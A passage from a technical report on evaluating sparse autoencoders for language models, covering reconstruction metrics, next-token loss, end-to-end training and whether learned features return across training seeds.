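The predictive SAE gains 0.05 over the ordinary SAE at equal L0 but only 0.01 at equal FVE, so making an ordinary SAE sparser could have given most of the benefit, with the same poorer reconstruction. Researchers can also match L0 and FVE at once by testing an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary SAE, saved when its FVE was still 0.72. *Size Doesn't Matter*, which proposes a different encoder, compares SAEs at matched reconstruction when it reports its gain in features that match human concepts. Papers on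 predictive methods could do the same.

### One hundredth of FVE

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the Temporal SAE provides its benefits without significantly worsening reconstruction. All of these dictionaries are limited to 20 active features.

| Model | Temporal | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

A drop of 0.01 in explained variance increases the error by a much larger proportion when little variance is left to explain. A fall from 0.95 to 0.94 raises the unexplained variance from 0.05 to 0.06, or by 20%. On Gemma, the fall from 0.76 to 0.75 raises it from 0.24 to 0.25, or by about 4%.

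The published figures are also rounded too coarsely to establish the 20% increase in unexplained variance. A value printed as 0.94 can be anything from 0.935 to 0.945, and 0.95 anything from 0.945 to 0.955, so the unexplained variance is between 0.055 and 0.065 for the Temporal SAE and between 0.045 and 0.055 for its baselines. The increase could be anywhere from 0% to 44% (0.065/0.045 − 1). For Gemma, the range is 0% to 9% against BatchTopK. A third decimal place would have narrowed these ranges considerably.

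An ablation suggests that the contrastive loss caused the poorer reconstruction on Pythia. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced it with the plain penalty on change, FVE rose by 0.01 and the share of live features by 0.06. The FVE difference is again rounded, and they don't report how much results vary between training runs.

A curve would also show how many more active features it would take to close the gap. In the research log, an SAE for Pythia-160M had an FVE of 0.924 with 16 active features and 0.938 with 32. On a curve that flat, recovering 0.01 takes about 1.6 times as many active features, or 33 instead of 20. Those SAEs had little training and the Temporal SAE's own curve may be steeper, so 33 is only an illustration. But most readers would hesitate to say a method has no downside if it needed 13 more active features per token to reconstruct equally well.

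FVE can also fail to reflect a loss of information. When Bhalla and colleagues took the contrastive partner from further back, the accuracy of part-of-speech probes fell by 0.10, but FVE was unchanged to two decimal places. The information may have moved to other features rather than disappeared, but users who rely on a few features for grammar would notice the change.

### The rise in next-token loss

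Squared error treats every direction of the activation alike, whereas the language model may be very sensitive to some directions and nearly indifferent to others. If the reconstruction differs from the activation by a small error δ, the loss changes by approximately

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss along coordinate i. Let the slopes be 0.01 and 0.5. An error of (2, 0) has a squared length of 4 and raises the loss by 0.02. An error of (0, 1) has a squared length of only 1 but raises the loss by 0.5. (For larger errors, the curvature of the loss matters too.)

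The direct test is to replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. This test is especially relevant to predictive SAEs because the next token often depends on grammar and exact wording, the information in an activation that a predictive objective does the least to preserve.

The research log contains a striking example from layer 12 of Pythia-410M. An SAE with eight active features had an FVE of 0.961, yet inserting its reconstruction raised the next-token loss by about 76%. The log attributes the high FVE to the uneven variance of the activations, and its measurements let us say how uneven. The participation ratio, which estimates the number of directions that share the variance, was 1.177. If direction i holds a share pᵢ of the variance, the ratio is

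1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

so the squared shares add up to 0.85. The largest share must then lie between 0.85 and √0.85, or 0.92. A dictionary that reproduced this one direction perfectly and nothing else would already have an FVE of at least 0.85. If the actual SAE did reproduce it perfectly, the missing 0.039 amounts to between a quarter and a half of all the remaining variance.

The log is weak evidence about language models in general, because each setting had a single seed and the SAEs had seen only 10 million tokens. Reconstructions of the larger model did more damage than those of Pythia-70M despite a higher FVE, but this order reversed when the researcher trained SAEs with 32 active features on 100 million tokens. Still, a high FVE can coexist with serious damage. In the 10-million-token runs, an SAE for Pythia-160M with an FVE of 0.938, close to the Temporal SAE's 0.94, raised the loss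 by 30%. Bhalla and colleagues don't report this loss for the Temporal SAE, so we can't compare the two.

### Choosing the normaliser

Papers convert the rise in loss into a score in different ways. Let L be the model's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L_zero its loss when zeros replace the activation. Two common scores are

relative rise = (L_SAE − L) / L

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L)

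Replacing the residual stream with zeros deletes everything the model has computed up to that layer, so almost any SAE looks good by comparison. Suppose L is 3.0 and L_zero is 12.0, and two SAEs give losses of 3.3 and 3.6. The second SAE raises the loss twice as much as the first, by 20% rather than 10%, but the two look similar when scored by the share of loss recovered, which is 97% for the first and 93% for the second.

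The relative rise is less suitable for comparing different language models, because L differs between them. The research log uses one minus this rise and includes a warning against comparing its values with scores based on zeros. For two SAEs on the same model and layer, the difference L_SAE − L is the clearest measure, provided the paper also gives L. Researchers can also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. It is never negative, so changes that help on some tokens and hurt on others don't cancel out.

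### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the reconstruction error is systematic. A slightly larger error may therefore matter more than it would if the error were random noise. Using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations, they fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error. On activations not used in the fit, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

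Engels and colleagues checked that shrinkage doesn't account for the result, since an SAE that made every reconstruction 10% too short would also have a perfectly predictable error. They suggest that the predictable part of the error contains features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. The rest seems to be a different kind of error, because new SAEs trained on it reconstructed it less well and produced features that were harder to explain. Both parts raised the next-token loss roughly in proportion to their size.

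Their paper also recounts a dispute about how harmful SAE errors are. Gurnee had found that inserting SAE reconstructions damaged predictions more than random changes of the same length, and called the errors pathological. Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, instead compared the errors with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and the excess damage disappeared. SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much harm as other realistic changes of their size. This is reassuring, but it isn't a reason to ignore an increase in the error.

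Researchers can examine a predictive SAE's additional error by subtracting each SAE's reconstruction from the activation and training the same probes on what remains. If a probe predicts part of speech much better from the predictive SAE's error than from the baseline's, the predictive objective has left more grammatical information out of the reconstruction. Researchers can also compare the errors token by token. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones, so if a predictive SAE has high error on different tokens, the predictive objective has probably changed what the dictionary covers.

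### Training on the model's output

One answer to the weakness of squared error is to stop training on it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted the SAE's output into the frozen language model during training and minimized

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

where y is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, ŷ is its distribution with the SAE inserted, and φ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This loss doesn't mention the activation itself.

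On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE with an average of 69.4 active features raised the next-token loss by 0.145 nats. The end-to-end SAE raised it by the same amount with an average of only 27.5. When both had the same average number of active features, the end-to-end SAE raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary one. This is strong evidence that ordinary SAEs use many of their active features to represent variance that matters little for the output.

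The end-to-end SAE reconstructed the activations of later layers much worse than the ordinary SAE did. The model could therefore be reaching nearly the same predictions through a different computation, in which case the SAE's features would be a poor guide to the original one. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a second version that also penalizes squared errors at all later layers. This version raised the loss by 0.125 nats with 36.8 active features, and its errors in the late layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for ordinary SAEs.

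A low next-token loss or a high FVE can therefore be misleading by itself. Anyone who claims that predictive features are the ones the model uses should report both, along with the errors at later layers.

### Codes that predict a neighbour

Cross-Chunk doesn't reconstruct its input at all, so its FVE measures how well it predicts a passage it hasn't seen. Wang and colleagues argue that comparing this number with an ordinary FVE would be unfair, because the task is harder. They divide each score by that of a reference with the same inputs and targets:

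reference-normalised FVE = FVE of the SAE / FVE of the reference

For Mean-Chunk, which reconstructs its own input, the reference is a perfect copy with an FVE of 1, so its score of 93.8% is an ordinary FVE of 0.938. For Cross-Chunk, the reference is a dense network trained to predict the neighbour, which has an FVE of 0.677. Wang and colleagues plot Cross-Chunk's score and describe it as approaching the reference, but don't state the number.

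Dividing by the reference's FVE makes sense because no method can predict the parts of a passage that can't be inferred from its neighbour, but it also makes the result depend on how good the reference is. An SAE with an FVE of 0.60 scores 89% against a reference of 0.677 but 97% against one of 0.62. Wang and colleagues tried three widths for the network and chose the smallest that came within 0.002 of the best, so a wider network of the same kind would probably not change much, though a different kind might.

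A combined score can rise even when all its components fall. For Joint-Chunk, Wang and colleagues divide the sum of the two FVEs, weighted as in training, by the same weighted sum for the references. From the lightest to the heaviest weight on the neighbour, both FVEs fell, but the combined score rose from 0.9355 to 0.9378. The SAE comes closer to its reference when predicting the neighbour, and the heavier weight made this task count for more. Wang and colleagues explain this and report the separate values, as every paper with a combined score should.

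A high normalised score also does not mean that the code describes the passage it came from. To measure this for Cross-Chunk, researchers could freeze its encoder, train a new decoder to reconstruct the input from the code, and report that decoder's FVE beside Mean-Chunk's.

Even Mean-Chunk's 0.938 isn't comparable with the FVE of a token-level SAE. If h is a token's activation, μ the average of its chunk and h̄ the overall mean, the variance splits into two parts:

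average of ‖h − h̄‖² = average of ‖h − μ‖² + average of ‖μ − h̄‖²

A chunk-level code can explain only the variance between chunk averages, not the differences between tokens in the same chunk. If those differences made up 70% of the total variance (an invented figure), a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.938 for the averages would correspond to about 0.28 for the tokens.

For the same reason, researchers can't simply insert a chunk's reconstruction at every token and measure the next-token loss. They could instead add the error in the average, μ̂ − μ, to each token's activation, which preserves the differences between tokens. They should then measure the loss only on the text after the chunk, because the average contains information about the chunk's later tokens.

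### When better reconstruction means worse features

David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso dispute the assumption behind all these comparisons. They argue that if L0 is too low, an SAE can reconstruct better by learning the wrong features. For example, suppose two perpendicular properties, (1, 0) and (0, 1), occur together in 20% of inputs, each occurs alone in 10%, and neither occurs in the remaining 60%. One dictionary contains the two true directions, and another contains (1, 0) and a mixture of both, (0.71, 0.71).

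| Dictionary | FVE, at most one active feature | FVE, at most two |
|---|---|---|
| True directions | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| One true, one mixed | 0.88 | 0.88 |

When only one feature may be active, the true dictionary must omit one property whenever both properties are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.2. The mixed dictionary reconstructs that case exactly and fails only when the second property occurs alone, for an average of 0.05. The total variance is 0.42, which gives the scores in the table. When two features may be active, the true dictionary has the lower error.

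Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in a larger artificial model with 50 features, of which about 11 were active at a time. When they allowed only one active feature, a trained SAE reconstructed much better than a dictionary of the true features, though its entries hardly resembled any true feature. When they allowed 11, the trained SAE recovered all 50. They conclude that plots of sparsity against reconstruction can favour the wrong dictionary.

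This is a serious argument for predictive SAEs, because a predictive objective might discourage features that mix properties merely because they occur together on one token. The features would then be better even though FVE was lower. But nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, so anyone could use the same argument to excuse worse reconstruction by any method. The argument counts as evidence only if it yields a testable prediction. If the predictive SAE reconstructs worse because L0 is low, the gap should shrink or reverse as L0 rises, as it does in the example. A gap that stays the same from 20 to 200 active features would need another explanation.

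Raising L0 can make rare features less consistent across paraphrases, even as reconstruction improves. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether features that fire on a text still fire on a paraphrase. Rare features did so 64.5% of the time with 32 active features, but only 49.7% with 128. The same increase reduced squared error in the widest dictionary from 1.35 to 0.89. Features just above the cutoff for selection stopped firing on the paraphrase in 94% of cases, compared with under 1% for those furthest above it.

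Part of this decline may be harmless. Some rare features represent exact wording and should disappear under paraphrase, and a higher limit lets in weaker activations. Still, raising a predictive SAE's L0 until its FVE matches the baseline's may make its features less reliable, which is a reason to compare the SAEs at equal L0 as well as at equal FVE.

### Refute, narrow or accept

Whether a loss in reconstruction counts against a claim depends on the claim. Researchers should decide in advance on the minimum gain and on how much next-token loss and unexplained variance may rise. They can then judge the claim by comparing the results in the table with these limits.

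| Verdict | Result |
|---|---|
| The loss refutes the claim | The paper claims no cost, and a loss exceeds its limit across the tested range of L0. Or the paper credits prediction, and an ordinary SAE with the same FVE does equally well. |
| The loss narrows the claim | The gain remains at equal L0 and at equal FVE, but the additional error contains a recognizable kind of content, such as grammar. The claim then holds only for the content that the code retains. |
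| The loss is an acceptable price | The paper states the loss, the gain remains in both comparisons, and the intended use doesn't need what is missing. |

Limits on reconstruction error should be strictest for claims about what the model uses. An account of how the model predicts the next word has to include grammar, which a dictionary for finding documents on a given subject can omit. A lower fraction of variance explained (FVE) may even be an improvement if next-token loss doesn't measurably rise and errors at later layers stay small.

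By this rule, the claim that the Temporal SAE loses nothing in reconstruction is undecided on Pythia, where the increase in unexplained variance could be between 0% and 44%. On Gemma the increase is at most 9%, which many users would accept, but that figure is for only one L0, and the next-token loss is unknown. Bhalla and colleagues have released their code and trained dictionaries, so others can measure that loss without training anything new.

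## Whether the same features return when training is repeated

Two training runs of a predictive SAE can reach the same FVE, next-token loss and probe accuracy but learn different features. If a paper presents a feature for changes of plan, and training again with a new seed produces no such feature, the original feature is weaker evidence about the language model than it seemed. The studies in this section trained their dictionaries without a predictive objective, so their results show how much features vary without one.

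### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so feature 12 of one run has nothing to do with feature 12 of the next. To find out which features returned, researchers train two SAEs that differ only in seed and scale every dictionary vector to length 1. They then compute the cosine between each entry of the first dictionary and each entry of the second. For two invented dictionaries of three entries, the result might be:

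| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the largest total cosine, which here pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Two of these pairs have a cosine above 0.7, the usual threshold, so two of the three features count as returned. A simpler rule matches each feature to its nearest counterpart, even if another feature has the same match. A3 would then match B2, and all three features would count as returned.

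Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter version that runs the assignment twice, once on the dictionary vectors and once on the encoder's weights. They count a feature as matched only if both assignments give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. They found that the simpler nearest-counterpart rule gave almost the same share of matches. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count alongside two looser scores: the average cosine to the nearest counterpart and the share of features whose nearest counterpart exceeds 0.7.

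A cosine threshold of 0.7 is loose because it accepts directions up to about 46° apart. A direction halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it could count as a match for either. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore checked whether matched features fire on the same tokens. In two of their three settings, the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a feature and its second-best match had a median of at most 0.03. In those two settings, at least, the threshold mostly identified real counterparts.

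The seeds also have to differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect the shared seed helped another group match features between neighbouring layers. A predictive SAE and a baseline trained from the same seed could resemble each other for the same reason.

### How similar random dictionaries are

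Even unrelated dictionaries have some similar entries, because a feature has thousands of candidates to match. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. It exceeds a value t with a probability of roughly exp(−dt²/2), so among m random directions about m·exp(−dt²/2) exceed t. This number falls to one at

t = √(2 ln m / d)

which is therefore a good estimate of the best match that chance provides. For 16,384 features it is 0.16 in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions and 0.09 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. An average best cosine of 0.2 would be close to chance in the first model and more than twice the chance level in the second.

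Two random dictionaries of this size would have almost no pairs above 0.7, so counts above that threshold hardly need this correction. But real dictionary vectors aren't spread evenly. They tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most, and this alone makes two dictionaries more alike. In an extreme case, if all 16,384 random directions lay within the same 23 dimensions, each would have about one partner above 0.7 by chance.

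Lim and colleagues built a null by applying a single random rotation to one whole dictionary, which preserves the spacing of its features. No pair of features then had a similarity above 0.7. But the rotation also turns the dictionary away from the high-variance directions, so this null can't show how much of the similarity comes from those directions. A stricter null would use random directions with the same covariance as the activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for one of their frozen decoders.

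### Reconstruction settles first

Dictionaries can reconstruct well long before they agree. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares every similarity score with the score of random dictionaries. In short training runs on stored activations, reconstruction looked finished while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the null. If the null is 0.160, that means a similarity of at most 0.162. Longer training raised the similarity, but agreement between the features' activations lagged behind. (A second version has the title *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*.)

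In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu followed the same process in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while the average best cosine kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. On a layer of Pythia-410M the multiple was 4.3 to 4.7, but this doesn't mean that the larger model's features were more reproducible, because the highest possible multiple depends on the random level. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a random level of 0.30 limits the multiple to 3.3, whereas a random level of 0.13 would allow almost 8.

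Liu also describes a misleading spike in similarity. Reinitializing features that had stopped firing raised it to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below that of the run without this step. A common way to revive such features is to point them at badly reconstructed inputs. Two runs on the same data would share many of those inputs, which may explain the spike.

On language models, whether the same features return depends heavily on the number of training examples. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million activations, the effect on next-token loss was close to the reference's, but only 2% of features had a strict match. With 50 million, 29% did. Probe accuracy barely changed with the amount of data, and explanation scores sometimes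 fell as it grew, so neither measure would have revealed the difference in features.

These numbers matter for the chunk-level dictionaries of Wang and colleagues, which had 65,536 features but were trained on only about five million chunk averages. Averages may need fewer examples than single tokens because they vary less. Still, anyone who wants to interpret individual Mean-Chunk or Cross-Chunk features should first train a second dictionary to check whether the same features return.

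### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. A strict match existed in another dictionary for 42% of one dictionary's features. The share was 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. The overlap fell when the dictionary had more features or more of them were active per token, and it rose with longer training.

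Across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of one dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret, so a good explanation doesn't show that a feature will return when training is repeated. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had an explanation score of 0.865, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

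Nine seeds give only a rough idea of how often any one feature comes back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated a reappearance probability for each feature:

p = (number of other runs with a cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

They call a feature stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Most features fell near one end or the other, and the average p was about 0.75. These groups are hard to tell apart in a study with few seeds. A feature with p = 0.75 has a match in both of two other runs 56% of the time, so it would often look perfectly stable in a three-seed experiment.

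The table shows how stability varied with the design of the SAE. All these dictionaries have 16,384 features. (For the TopK SAE with 64 active features, a second table in the study gives 45% stable and 8% unstable.)

| SAE | L0 | FVE | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
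| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At nearly equal FVE, the L1 dictionary was more stable than the TopK one, though it used almost three times as many active features. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less stable, in their case at matched sparsity. The HierarchicalTopK SAE, which is trained to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels at once, was more stable than an ordinary TopK SAE at the same L0 but reconstructed less well. The Temporal SAE also has a nested reconstruction loss, which might explain any stability advantage it showed over a BatchTopK SAE, so the Matryoshka SAE is again the better baseline.

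Gerasimov and colleagues report that 56% of features are stable and 1% are unstable at the layer of Gemma-2-2B that the Temporal and Persistent SAEs use. These figures could be compared with those for a predictive SAE of the same size, if its L0 and training data are also similar.

### Can consistency be pushed higher?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, take a more optimistic view. They want every SAE paper to report consistency beside reconstruction and sparsity, and they propose the average cosine under the best one-to-one assignment π as the measure:

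PW-MCC = (1/m) · Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))|

On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features scored about 0.80. TopK and BatchTopK scored highest of seven designs, above the standard L1 SAE. The other two studies found the opposite ranking.

Part of the conflict may come from the measure. An average of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a partner at 0.80, or that 80% have one at 0.95 and the rest have one at 0.20. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave each design its highest consistency. Their standard SAE had many features that almost never fired, which lowered its average, and a different training recipe might have raised it. The three studies therefore don't support a general rule about which design is more stable.

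They also found that the average cosine between matched features rose with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. Features that persist over a passage fire on many tokens, so a predictive SAE could look more consistent simply because more of its features are common. Researchers should compare features of equal frequency before attributing the consistency to the predictive objective.

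Song and colleagues also show that a low consistency score can result from too many dictionary entries as well as too few. They generated artificial data with 80 true features and trained SAEs with 160 entries. The best-matching entries recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but dictionaries from two separate runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each run filled its spare entries differently. With 80 entries for 800 true features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60.

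High consistency across runs is limited evidence that a dictionary has learned predictive features. A feature that tracks position would probably return in every run, because every text has positions. Repeated runs with one design also share its biases. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves that at the optimum of the standard L1 objective, no feature can fire only when another feature is active. Such a dictionary can't contain both "base64 text" and "digits in base64 text" as we would describe them, even if the language model represents both. Every run that reaches the optimum will break up this hierarchy, so agreement between those runs can't show whether the language model does too.

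### What stable and unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable features, the ones that fail to return, matter by removing them from the code and measuring the effect on FVE and next-token loss. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. This more than made up for the difference in firing rate, since four times as many unstable features account for about 1.6 times as many activations. Removing the unstable features still changed both measures only slightly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

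Stable features therefore account for most of the dictionary's contribution to reconstruction and to the model's next prediction. This does not show whether they also carry most of the information about text 20 tokens later. A study of predictive SAEs could test that by repeating the removal with incremental prediction as the score.

Stable and unstable features also have different descriptions. Among well-explained features, "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32% of the stable group's. GPT-5 could tell the groups apart with 88% accuracy on 100 test items using only the descriptions. Typical unstable features responded to fragments such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or constructions like "so as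 to".

Stability also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a randomly initialized one better than explanation scores did. In the random model, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic explanations still often scored well.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialize new SAEs. After brief training, these SAEs reconstructed about as well as ordinary ones. But during that training, some features drifted towards directions that rarely return, which suggests that these unstable directions help with reconstruction. More data doesn't eliminate unstable features, and about 8% of features were still unstable even after 10 billion training tokens.

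Lim and colleagues offer a partial substitute for repeated training when a team can do only one run. They predicted whether a feature returns from six numbers measured on a single SAE, such as how often and how strongly the feature fires. A randomly chosen stable feature scored higher than a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. The method transferred well from Pythia-70M to larger Pythia models and less well to GPT-2. Its weights come from TopK dictionaries, so a team would need to check them on at least one predictive SAE trained from several seeds.

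### From features to subspaces

When a feature fails to return, the information it carried may still be there in another form. Suppose the first run has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the second run has

(2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The largest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so by the usual threshold none of the features returned. Yet the directions within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. A linear probe given the activation's projections onto all three directions therefore does equally well with either set.

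Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the instability. They found the r directions that capture most of the squared length of one run's unstable features, then measured how much of another run's unstable features those directions captured. They captured nearly as much as the second run's own best r directions. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognize unstable features from their dictionary vectors, and it worked almost as well on a new run as on the run it was trained on.

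An experiment with artificial data shows that the mechanism can work. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

Real unstable features are much less confined than that. Their effective rank, an estimate of how many directions they occupy, was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. The same number of stable features occupied about 620 dimensions. A 450-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 59% of a random vector's squared length, which makes a large overlap between runs less surprising. The classifier is better evidence because it depends on something specific to the unstable features.

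Crowding, where too many features share too few dimensions, also poorly explains why features fail to return. The artificial example has ten features for each dimension of the plane. In GPT-2, the unstable features are less crowded than the stable ones: about 1,600 unstable features occupy some 500 dimensions, roughly three per dimension, while about 8,500 stable features occupy at most 768, at least eleven per dimension. Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable, although they had expected the opposite because a crowded region leaves more ways to arrange features. Smaller crowded regions may exist among the unstable features, and Gerasimov and colleagues say that their model doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises in the way it describes.

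Even where the explanation is right, it supports only a narrower claim about features. If the feature for changes of plan doesn't return but its subspace does, researchers can still claim that the subspace contains the information, but not that one direction in it stands for changes of plan. SAEs are appealing because each entry can be read separately. Nobody can read a subspace of 450 dimensions that way, though one of two or three might still be interpretable.

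The narrower claim needs a separate test because simpler methods find subspaces too. Researchers could fix a group of features in one run, find the matching subspace in a second run, and use projections onto it to predict later activations on new documents. They would then repeat the prediction with a subspace of the same dimension from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance without sparsity. If the incremental prediction is 0.045 for the SAE's subspace and 0.044 for PCA's, the SAE's subspace contains the information, but the predictive objective wasn't needed to find it.

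### When theory guarantees one dictionary

Ghosh and colleagues list four mathematical conditions under which training on enough data must lead to the same dictionary. The runs must have the same objective, the training sample must represent the full distribution, training must approach the best possible solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the features.

Researchers can ensure the first condition and approach the second. The third is doubtful because SAE training can settle in many local optima, which Paulo and Belrose blame for the instability they found. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet.

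Song and colleagues use a classical result to show that repeated training should return the same features only if the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, which requires any two different codes with at most k active features to give different reconstructions. The toy dictionary from the beginning of this report fails this condition for k = 2, because 5d₄ and 3d₁ + 4d₂ both equal (3, 4, 0). The condition cannot hold if 2k exceeds the number of dimensions. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 64, 128 and 256 on activations with 512 dimensions, and found that 64%, 56% and 3% of the features were stable. At k = 256, 2k is exactly at the limit, but most of that SAE's features also hardly ever fired, so the theory may not be the whole explanation.

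The classical result requires exact reconstruction as well, and a sufficiently varied set of examples. The size it gives for this set is

n = k · (number of ways to choose k features from m)²

For m = 16,384 and k = 20, the theorem requires n to be about 10¹³³ samples, while SAEs train on about 10⁹ tokens. A much smaller set might be enough in practice, but the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, and the Temporal SAE and its baselines leave about a quarter of the variance unexplained on Gemma.

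Even a unique dictionary would not determine which features are active. With the toy dictionary, two encoders could give the same activation different codes that both reconstruct it exactly. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries allow this for any encoder that meets the theorem's conditions. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise concludes that finding the right dictionary doesn't guarantee the right codes. Matching studies should therefore compare feature activations as well as directions.

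To rule such ambiguity out, Nelson and colleagues require that combining features roughly preserves length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the dictionary and δ is a small number. The condition must hold for every code z whose active features come from two codes that occur in the data. In effect, the features active in any two such codes must be nearly perpendicular to one another. This is easier to check than the classical version, which covers every possible combination of features.

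Their theory also assumes that any feature can be the only one that two inputs have in common. Language violates this assumption because a feature for animals should be active whenever a feature for dogs is, so two texts can never share only the dog feature. Peng and colleagues allow for such hierarchies in their theory. In their experiments on models that turn whole texts into vectors, 26% to 59% of features matched between dictionaries trained on different text collections, compared with 0% for most pairs when they used PCA components. Some features therefore return even when the training data changes, although the theory's other assumptions, such as an appropriate choice of sparsity, remain hard to verify.

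Depending on the loss, a predictive objective might make the dictionary more nearly unique by favouring one arrangement of features over others that reconstruct equally well. The Temporal SAE compares codes by cosine similarity, which doesn't change if all codes are rotated in the same way. Its contrastive term therefore can't favour one rotation of the features over another, and only the sparsity limit and the ban on negative activations can. In the Persistent SAE, each feature has its own rate of decay. A rotation that mixes a slow feature with a fast one would change the result, so this method could separate the two more reliably, but it would still not distinguish between features with the same rate. Both predictions are easy to test by training each method with five seeds.

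### A new feature or another seed's feature

Papers on predictive SAEs often show features that the baseline dictionary lacks. Before attributing these features to the predictive objective, researchers need to know what share of a second baseline's features the first baseline also lacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that 45% of a predictive SAE's features have no match in an ordinary SAE, and that 40% of a second ordinary SAE's features have no match in the first. Then at most 5 of the 45 percentage points are evidence that the objective changed what the dictionary contains.

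Testing whether the predictive objective produced a single feature requires training both predictive and ordinary dictionaries with several seeds. If the feature returns in all five predictive dictionaries and in none of five ordinary ones, that is good evidence that the objective is responsible. Finding it in one predictive dictionary and no ordinary one isn't good evidence, because Paulo and Belrose found that about a third of ordinary features appeared in only one of nine runs. Researchers should choose the feature in one predictive run and look for it in the others.

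### Which claims survive

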